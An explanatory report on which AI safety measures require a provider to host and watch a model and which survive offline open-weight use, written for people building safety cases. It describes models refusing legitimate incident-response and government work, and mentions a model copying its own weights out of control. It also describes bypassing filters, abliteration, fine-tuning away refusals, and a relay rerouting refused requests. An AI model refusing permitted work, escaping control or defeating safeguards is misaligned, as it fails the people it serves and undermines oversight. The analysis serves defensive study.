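# AI safety measures that need the provider to watch deployment, and those that still work when the weights run offline

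## What hosting lets a provider do, and four questions to ask of any safety measure

AI safety measures are the techniques and procedures that developers use to keep an AI model from causing harm, whether through misuse or through the model's own behavior. Some, such as training the model to decline dangerous requests, are part of the model and go wherever a copy of it goes. Others are things a company does while people use the model, such as scanning traffic, blocking some requests, closing accounts and swapping in corrected versions. A company can do those things only on computers it controls. This matters to anyone who writes or judges a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. For example, a safety case that relies on account bans does not hold for a copy of the model running on someone else's laptop.

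### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Running the model to get an output is called inference. Training a finished model further on new data is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do both without permission.

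The provider is the organisation that trained the model and decides how to release it. The operator is whoever runs a given copy, which may be the provider, a customer, a hosting company or a private person. In a hosted deployment, the provider is also the operator. It keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Some providers also sell fine-tuning this way, training the model on the customer's data while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

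An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download. People often loosely call these models "open source", though the training data and code usually stay private. They are not far behind closed models. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months in mid-2026.

Offline deployment means that the model runs where the provider can neither see its use nor intervene, even if the machine has an internet connection. A downloaded model on a rented cloud server is offline, and so is a stolen copy of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

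### Four powers of a host

A company that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Toh and Jain (2026) list these abilities in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* as part of their argument against open release of the most capable systems. The abilities fall into four groups: observing use, intervening in it, updating the model or its safeguards, and withdrawing the model.

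Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how a provider can observe misuse and intervene. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company's investigators found, among other cases, a suspected Russian espionage group that had built agents on Claude to check whether security products flagged its malware and rewrite any that was flagged. Anthropic could describe the group's tools, its targets (more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe) and the online handle of one member. It disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it saw fit.

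Providers can still miss misuse or catch it late. The espionage group had stolen a great deal before Anthropic stopped it. In another case, extortionists worked for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from one of their victims, so their traffic appeared under the victim's name. Providers also see requests and answers, but much less of what people then do with the answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls the provider's view of downstream use "narrow" for this reason.

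Being watched may also deter people. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from hosted models because using them could expose their techniques and targets, and that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 removed that worry. The espionage group used a hosted model anyway, so the deterrent was partial at best.

A provider that hosts a model can update it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. Nobody can reverse that release, because users have their own copies of the weights.

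The bluntest power hosting gives a provider is the ability to withdraw a model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 when the US government restricted access to it in June 2026. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later. Once that model's weights were public, neither Z.ai nor any government could have suspended it.

Safeguards on hosted models also hinder some honest users. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts open models for download, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its production systems. Its response team first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but these refused requests that contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran agents on its own copy of GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, which kept the evidence inside the company. *Who Does Withholding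 Delay?* (2026) describes the episode and notes that Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems, with a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback.

### One request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone wants a model to rewrite a piece of malware so that a common antivirus program no longer flags it.

A user of a hosted model needs an account or a key, so each request arrives with an identity attached, though it may be false. A filter, a separate program that looks for forbidden content, scans the request before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because its developers trained it to. If the model complies, another filter scans the answer and can cut it off. The provider may also log the exchange. If an analyst finds forty similar requests from the same account a week later, the analyst can close the account and add a filter rule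 that applies to every customer the same day. If the fault lies in the model, the provider can replace it or switch it off.

Now he downloads an open-weight model of similar skill, runs it on his own computer, and types the same request. No filter checks it unless he installed one, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial for anyone who holds a model to disable the filters that come with it. The refusal training remains because it is in the weights. But he can rephrase the request as often as he likes, with no rate limit and no log, or download a version from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

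Once requests stop crossing its network, the provider can't observe them, so it can't intervene to block them. To update the model, the developer can publish corrected weights, but Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee anyone will adopt them, and this man has every reason to keep the old file. To withdraw the model, the developer can only take down the download page. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but every stored or re-uploaded copy still works.

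Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Licence terms do little to restore the control a provider loses by releasing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited such use.

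### Four kinds of safeguard

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four categories that differ in how much control over the deployment they require. Measures that limit capability need the least. A developer can leave documents about biological weapons out of the training data, or try to train such knowledge out of a finished model (unlearning). The second category aligns behaviour, so that a model that could help with an attack declines to. Control measures are for models that have the dangerous ability and also behave badly. They include content filters, probes that look for signs of scheming in the model's internal activity, and a second, more trusted model that edits suspicious outputs. Access protocols need the most control, since the provider decides who may use the model and can shut it down.

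The paper rules out both access protocols and control measures for open-weight models. Nobody can restrict access to a model that anyone can download, and a filter cannot constrain a malicious user who has a copy of the model.

Filters and logs can still work offline when whoever runs the model chooses to use them, though they won't stop a malicious user who runs it. A hospital that downloads a model can add filters and keep logs, and these will work on its own staff, but the provider can no longer require them. A safety case also can't rest on the assumption that a safeguard will last because it is built into the weights. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

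### Four questions

The four categories describe where a safeguard acts. A safety case also needs to establish who can apply it and whether it will last, which takes four questions:

1. Does the measure need someone to see the model running?
2. Does it need power to intervene, update or withdraw?
3. Could the operator do this instead of the provider?
4. Does it survive if the holder of the weights changes them?

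Some safety measures require the provider to see how a model is used, some require it to be able to intervene, and some require both. A cap on requests per hour restricts a user without anyone reading what they write. Studying logs for signs of a new kind of fraud requires access to the traffic but no control over it. An account ban requires both. A company that hosts an open-weight model can ban its own customers, but a banned customer can go to another host or download the weights.

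Tse and colleagues describe open release as moving the capacity for oversight from the developer to the people downstream. The third question is whether those people can carry out a particular measure themselves. They can for some measures, and a few are better handled by the operator anyway. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent has and the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) it works in. The operator sets both. But a "yes" to the third question shows only that operators could apply the measure. The safety case still needs some reason to believe they will, since the provider can't check.

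The fourth question rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work laborious. It is therefore more useful to estimate how much data, skill and computing time an attacker needs. Tampering here also includes attacks that leave the weights unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that someone who runs the model can alter its internal states during inference, which can bypass refusals and draw out supposedly unlearned knowledge.

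The fourth question also applies to test results. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation covers one specific model, and that its result does not carry over to derivatives, the changed copies that other people make and often publish. A provider that tested its model well before release may still know little about the version most people end up using.

### Four offline cases

How well a measure works also depends on who has the copy. Holders of offline copies differ enough that a single conclusion about "offline use" would be misleading.

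The mildest case is an operator who runs the model unchanged, such as a clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own premises. The weights are the ones the provider tested, so they keep whatever training put into them. The clinic has outside filters and later corrections only if it installs them. Users can still get round the model's refusals through prompts alone. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary users can rely on published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

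A second operator means no harm but weakens the model by careless fine-tuning. For example, a firm trains it on its own support transcripts, and the model stops refusing some requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues cite research in which even benign, commonly used datasets degraded a model's safety training. The firm may never notice, because it was checking whether the model answered customers better. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the firm may then publish the weakened model or offer it through an API, where malicious strangers can reach it.

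In the third case, someone deliberately tampers with the model. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These are models whose weights someone has edited to remove their ability to refuse. One interviewee estimated that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do this. Larger models are harder to modify, but a safety case can't rely much on skilled attackers being scarce. Tse and colleagues observe that one professional team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to download.

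The last case is a copy that no responsible person supervises, whether its weights are intact or altered. It might be a stolen model, a fraudster's tool, or an agent that somebody started on a rented server and forgot. This case overlaps with deliberate tampering, but it needs separate treatment because it removes the fallback in the third question. There is no responsible operator to add a filter, install a correction or read a log. It is also the hardest case for harm that comes from the model's own conduct. Someone at the clinic can unplug its agent if it starts deleting files, but an unsupervised agent continues until an outsider notices the damage and traces it to a machine.

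## Establish who can see and stop the running model

From March 2025 the US Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of closed-weight Claude models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The department reached the models through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. These facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits between the company and the department. For a safety case, the deployment therefore counts as offline, although most people would call it hosted.

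*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) goes beyond "hosted or open" and sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The levels are ordered by how much outsiders receive, which is a poor guide to what the provider can see. Solaiman describes cloud access as letting the provider track users, but the provider couldn't do this with Claude Gov.

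The ten arrangements below are ordered roughly from most to least visible. The provider holds all four powers (observing, intervening, updating and withdrawing) in the first and none in the last two. In between, some powers weaken or pass to somebody else.

### On the provider's own servers

A provider that hosts the model and keeps logs has all four powers, and it can use them without anyone's permission because it runs the servers. It still can't see everything. Solaiman notes that a provider can't fully monitor whether users share their screens or credentials, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists buying access through intermediaries among the ways well-resourced adversaries get around restrictions.

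Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning under the name Tinker, and its customers bring their own data and training procedures. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* rates this as riskier than an ordinary API, because fine-tuning makes more serious misuse possible, but less risky than releasing weights, because the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in that ranking, but the reasoning is sound as long as the tuned weights stay on its servers. If customers export them, the provider loses those controls over the exported copies. Even without export, the provider hosts many models that differ from the one it tested, and a correction to the original may not reach the tuned copies until someone retrains them.

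A customer such as a law firm or hospital may ask for a no-retention agreement, under which the provider processes each request and then deletes the content. Filters can still scan and block a request as it passes through, but the provider can't review it later. An analyst who learns of a new fraud technique on Friday can't search Monday's traffic for it, and nobody can link requests that look alarming only when read together.

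How much information the provider loses depends on the contract, which may let the provider keep account names, request counts or filter results, and may exempt flagged conversations from deletion. Terms can differ between customers of the same model. A provider that says it logs its traffic may therefore log only some of it, and a safety case needs to establish how much.

### When another party runs the servers, or hardware hides the data

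Developers also sell models through other companies' clouds. If the cloud company runs the model, it holds the accounts and any logs, and the developer sees only what the contract allows. The developer can supply a corrected version, but the cloud company has to install it.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic, once it became aware of the problem, worked with third-party partners and the government to fix it. Customers have reason to report refusals that block their legitimate work but not to report their own misuse, so the developer depends on the cloud company to notice misuse and report it.

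Confidential computing protects data with hardware instead of relying on a promise. The processor encrypts a sealed area of memory and holds the key itself, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests an attestation, a signed record from the chip that identifies the program inside the sealed area. If the program is the expected one, the software encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it.

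If the provider hosts a model this way, it can no longer observe content, provided the chip's protections hold. It can still intervene a little. A filter built into the sealed program can read each prompt and block some, though no person learns what it blocked unless the program reports it. The provider can also close an account or turn off the machine. What it can't do is make a quiet exception to investigate a suspicious customer, which a company bound only by a no-retention contract could physically do. (The same technique can run the other way and hide the provider's weights from a customer who hosts them.)

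A private or government network cut off from the provider further limits what the provider can see and stop. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Deployed models were static, so to change one, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the department tested before approving it for use. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

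The department and its contractors could thus observe the model, intervene, withdraw it and veto updates. The usage policy still applied, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Only the department's own side could check whether the department was following the policy.

### On other people's machines

A model on a phone or laptop may be packaged in the provider's app. The app can include filters, report some usage and download new versions, but only while the owner leaves it intact and connected. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes powerful on-device models as hard to monitor.

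Hardware requirements used to limit who could run capable models offline, and to some extent they still do. According to early-2025 figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, but a small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, trained to imitate the full model, ran on a personal computer. A safety case that relies on users lacking the hardware has to account for better small models and rented machines.

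Once the weights are public, each host or user has any remaining power to monitor or stop their own copy, and the provider has only its licence. Some developers try to keep some control by approving each person who downloads the weights. Solaiman considers this unreliable as a technical mechanism, because an approved user can share the weights, but still of some value as a barrier.

Stolen weights come with no agreement between the developer and whoever runs them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before a planned release of the weights. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later, so Stability AI lost control of its timetable. After such a leak, a developer that never meant to release its weights would lose every part of its safety case that depends on hosting, perhaps without knowing it. Someone can also get a comparable ability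 by distilling a hosted model's outputs into a new model, and the original provider has no powers over that model either.

In the last arrangement, a model has copied its own weights to a machine outside the provider's control. Unlike a theft, this need not involve any human operator. The machine's owner is best placed to stop the model. That owner might be a cloud company renting the machine out or a firm whose server the model has broken into.

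| Arrangement | Observe | Intervene | Update | Withdraw | Who else holds power | What enforces the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with logs | Live and afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Provider runs the servers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Use and training data | Yes | Yes, but tuned copies may need retraining | Yes, unless customers can export weights | Customer chooses what the model learns | Provider runs the servers |
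| Hosted, no retention | Live only | Yes, request by request | Yes | Yes | Customer keeps the only full record | Contract |
| Another company's cloud | What the cloud company shares | Through the cloud company | Cloud company installs it | As the contract allows | Cloud company | Contract |
| Confidential computing on the provider's servers | No content | Built-in filters, account closure | Yes, with a new attestation | Yes | Customer checks which program runs | Hardware |
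| Isolated private or government network | No | No | Customer decides whether to install | Can only stop supplying new models | Customer and its contractors | Contract |
| Phone or laptop app | What the app reports | Filters in the app | If the owner connects and accepts | Can end support, but the file remains | Device owner | App design and licence |
| Public weights | No | No | Can publish a new version | No | Every host and user | Licence |
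| Stolen weights | No | No | No | No | Thief, owner of the hardware | Nothing |
| Self-copied model | No | No | No | No | Owner of the hardware | Nothing |

One model can belong in several rows at once. Claude was available as a monitored commercial service while Claude Gov ran where Anthropic couldn't see it, so a single safety case for "Claude" would have been accurate for only one of the two deployments.

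### When the customer sees the provider as the risk

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but dropped most of its other restrictions. In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

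Anthropic answered that it lacked the power to do so. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stated that after deployment the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems", and that it could influence the department's use of its models only beforehand. A provider would normally want to tell a safety reviewer nearly the opposite. The statement also helped Anthropic in court, but there is less reason for caution because the government offered no rebuttal, and the Northern District of California found that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access. On 27 August that court held one of the designations unlawful.

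The second designation went to a different court, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a broader procurement law of 2018. They pointed to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once, so they did not need to find a back door. The refusals at the CDC involved the commercial model, so they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaved.

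The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's critical reading, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

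The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it had no remote kill switch. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Isolation therefore ends the provider's control over the installed copy, but a customer who wants better models still needs new versions from the provider. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

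Trained-in limits are among the few safeguards that still work on an isolated customer's network, but the majority treated them as the risk. A customer who shares that view may insist on a version without them, or buy from a provider that never trained them in. A safety case for an isolated customer should therefore name the exact version the customer will run and the limits it retains.

Asking how a customer uses a model can also hurt a provider. In his memorandum, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the court record, this claim stems from a comment an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. The comment's meaning is unclear, and Anthropic's chief executive told the department that the company had no objection to the use. A provider that can't see how a customer uses its model has few ways to find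 out other than asking, and after this dispute it may hesitate to ask.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues from three earlier reversals that the court probably will.

### What to ask a provider that says it monitors deployment

A reviewer should ask for contracts, which show what the provider may do, and for operating records, which show whether it does it.

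- **How much of the model's use can the provider's staff examine?** Ask for a breakdown of traffic by arrangement, including cloud resale, no-retention customers and government networks. The breakdown should also identify deployments whose traffic the provider can't count.
- **Which customers are exempt from logging, and who approved the exemptions?** The retention terms, the approval policy and a current register of exemptions would answer this. The register matters most, because standard terms may not cover the largest customers.
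- **What does the provider delete, and when?** A retention schedule gives the rule. An auditor's test of the live system shows whether deletion follows it, and whether flagged conversations really survive.
- **Who acts on an alert when another company runs the model?** The reseller agreement should name the party responsible and set a deadline. Records of past referrals would show how long the cloud company took to pass on a warning and how long the provider took to respond.
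- **Can the provider stop a running copy without the operator's help?** Look for a system diagram showing who holds administrator access, and the timed results of a shutdown drill. If the operator has to cooperate, its written commitment belongs in the safety case.
- **Can a customer leave with the weights?** The fine-tuning documentation should state whether export is possible. For models installed on a customer's premises, ask for the delivery record and the access rules for the stored file.
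- **If nobody at the provider can read the traffic, who can?** For an isolated network, ask the customer to name the people who read the risk scores and describe what they do about a high one. For confidential computing, ask for the attestation record and the source code of the sealed program, so that an engineer can check which filters it contains and what it reports.

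## Monitor users: filters, account bans and verified access

To stop people misusing a model, a provider that can see its traffic can filter individual requests, look for patterns in an account's history, check who its customers are, close accounts, and repair its defences after somebody gets past them. Published tests and investigations suggest that these measures make serious misuse of a hosted model slower and harder. Very few of them work on a copy that runs offline.

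### From a single request to a repaired defence

Most providers start with classifiers, which filter prompts and answers. Anthropic's testers got past a pair of them by disguising harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that judges each answer together with its prompt.

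The new system works in two stages. As the model writes, a probe computes a harm score from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Smoothing the score over neighbouring words keeps one odd word from stopping an answer. If the score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built from a small Claude model also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and cuts off the answer if the result is too high. The provider must be able to observe the exchange and intervene, but no person has to read it.

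A provider can also do something milder than refuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests from its GPT-5.3-Codex model to a fallback model.

Some misuse looks harmless one exchange at a time. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps whose users thought everyone was human. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. To catch a case like this, analysts have to compare many conversations and accounts, so they need to be able to observe usage and keep records that go back far enough. Those records can also reveal how an operation avoids detection. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, including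 the precautions they took to stay hidden.

An account's history can also change how the provider treats its next request. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

Identity checks help when defenders and attackers would make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme in February that gives security professionals models that refuse less of their work. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. From October, they also need a physical security key to keep their access, according to OpenAI's help page. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, and only the higher one reduces Astra's refusals.

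Providers can intervene before any request arrives by verifying users. If verification goes wrong on a hosted model, the provider can correct the mistake. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected accounts and asked their holders to apply again. A provider can also withdraw a permissive model from everyone, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-5.5-Cyber on its API in February 2027.

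Trusted access still depends on the provider seeing what approved users do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's permissive models might come with limits for customers who have no-retention contracts or use other companies' platforms, where OpenAI sees less. Customers with no-retention contracts must now set up an additional safety-processing step before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

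A provider can ban an account that it concludes is abusing the model. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. A ban depends on someone first observing the abuse, though not always the provider. For example, OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, as it recounts in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

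The last step is repair. After someone finds a new bypass, the provider uses its power to update by retraining a classifier or adding a rule. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for new bypasses of Astra's safeguards. It also runs regression tests, which retry every bypass found in earlier rounds, so that a new version does not bring back an old weakness.

### How hard the filters are to beat

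Anthropic ran the most detailed recent test; it has an interest in the result but published the failures too. Cunningham and colleagues gave human testers eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered bounties for a single method that would get detailed answers across the set. An automated grader counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

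Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the two-stage system over an estimated 1,736 hours. After 30 hours, they found one method that worked on more than five of the eight questions, but they found none that worked on all eight. The older system, which had separate filters for prompts and answers, had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four. The two-stage system did better, but chance could explain part of the difference, and the bounty terms and questions changed during the series of tests.

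Determined experts can do better than bounty hunters. Specialists working outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find methods that worked across the questions, against an intermediate version of the system without the probe. A safety case should therefore treat the bounty result as an estimate of how much effort an attacker needs, and specify which attackers it covers.

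Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods of disguise that worked on the older system cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Because the two losses differed so much, an attacker could probably find a method that lowers the score less.

The system seems to inconvenience honest users little on average. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate would be lower. A working biologist should still expect more false alarms than the average user, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The system needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the older filters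 did, which is not the same as 3.5% of the computing needed to run Claude.

These results cover weapons of mass destruction, where a provider can draw a fairly clear line between acceptable and harmful requests. They don't show that filters work as well on fraud or hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the models' trained refusals rather than the filters around them. Astra still let through about one request in twelve, and the filters are meant to catch such requests. OpenAI expects the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work.

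### Two campaigns that a provider found in its own logs

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange, but investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a no-retention service to hide the content.

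Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator was back within days. He then changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through companies with no-retention agreements.

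The filter blocked the dangerous request and the investigation uncovered a network, but the bans delayed it by only days. Anthropic had a similar experience with a campaign that it attributes to Alibaba and that aimed to copy Claude's abilities. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

The second campaign is better evidence for filters. A researcher outside the US spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models had stricter classifiers, so all of the work took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's own estimate, these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The company doesn't claim that the scientists in any of its biology cases intended harm.

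Other cases in the same report show the limits of filters. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. By design, the classifier also left two toxin projects largely unhindered, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can determine a user's intent from work like this, and that advanced biological abilities can safely be offered only to verified users.

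Threat reports like these prove that providers catch some serious misuse. The reports can't show what share providers catch, because nobody knows how many cases they miss. Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

### What is left offline

Bans and identity checks are gone, and account histories exist only if the operator keeps them.

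Filters are a little more useful offline. A developer can publish a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts and answers, together with the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can switch it off, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such safeguards as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as something companies can build into their own products. Tse and colleagues agree.

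Unlike safeguards inside the main model, a guard model has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. A probe depends on the internal activity of one particular model, which fine-tuning can change, so an operator who tunes that model should retest the probe and perhaps refit it.

Central repair is harder when the weights run offline, because the developer can't make operators install a correction and no longer sees the attacks that get through, which are its main source of examples. As a partial substitute, Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people are doing with downloaded ones. A developer that offers the same model both ways could use its hosted traffic to improve the guard model it publishes, but it would learn little about people who avoid the hosted version because it is monitored.

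A safeguard trained into the weights can still depend on a signal from outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to be able to refuse more broadly when OpenAI has flagged the user as high risk. A stolen copy of Astra would still have that ability, but OpenAI could not flag the person using it.

### The objection that misuse plans presume monitoring

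*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, criticises the whole field for neglecting open models. It responds to "The Adolescence of Technology", in which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei sets out the dangers of advanced AI and defences against them. Amodei's essay is nearly 20,000 words long and never mentions open models. He relies on trained-in principles, on classifiers that block dangerous answers, and on keeping powerful AI away from bad actors. The critic replies that users of an open model already have access to it, and can remove the principles and switch off the classifiers.

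This criticism is strong when applied to a plan for the whole world, and Anthropic's own later findings support it. If advanced biological help is safe only for verified users, no developer can safely release the weights of a model that can provide it. The platform that sent refused requests on to other models also shows how a gap in one company's defences can undo another's work. The criticism does not undermine Anthropic's safety case for Claude, however, because a company can rely on monitoring for as long as it keeps its weights to itself.

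Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, replied to the critic that he expects governments and companies with far stronger closed models to find and stop a terrorist group that uses an open one. The critic objects that this would take near-global surveillance, which few AI leaders will defend in public and no country could impose alone. It would also require closed models to keep a long lead, but the essay estimated that open models lag by only 6 to 12 months, and AISI's later estimate for cyber skills was even shorter.

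The largest open-weight models still need servers. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Everyone else will tend to use a hosting company, which can see their requests and close their accounts.

This holds for casual users who take the easiest route, if the host looks for misuse. It holds less well for anyone who rents a bare machine and installs the model himself, because the cloud company has his name but normally can't see his prompts. Once a skilled team has published a version without refusals, he doesn't need much expertise, just enough money to rent the machine.

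Well-resourced actors are also the ones a safety case may most need to cover. Anthropic found a China-based defence researcher who was using Claude to build software for targeting air defences while running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban his accounts but could not stop the other model. A safety case can therefore count the need for servers only as a delay for some users.

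### The four offline cases

The clinic that runs the model unchanged can rebuild most of these measures locally, and it knows its staff better than a provider would. But it can't compare their requests with traffic from thousands of other customers, and its filter will become outdated unless somebody updates it.

A guard model helps the firm that fine-tunes carelessly more than it helps the clinic, because it can catch harmful answers that the weakened model no longer refuses to give. That protection ends if the firm publishes the tuned weights without the guard model.

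A safety case should not count user monitoring as protection against someone who tampers with a model on purpose, because they will remove the filter along with the refusals. A provider may still notice them if they also use a hosted model, as the defence researcher did, but they can choose not to.

Filters can't be relied on when a copy of the model runs unsupervised. A filter can be a separate program from the weights, so someone who steals the weights may not have it. An agent that was left running and forgotten might still have a filter, which would keep blocking some requests.

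## Supervise the model itself: control measures and visible reasoning

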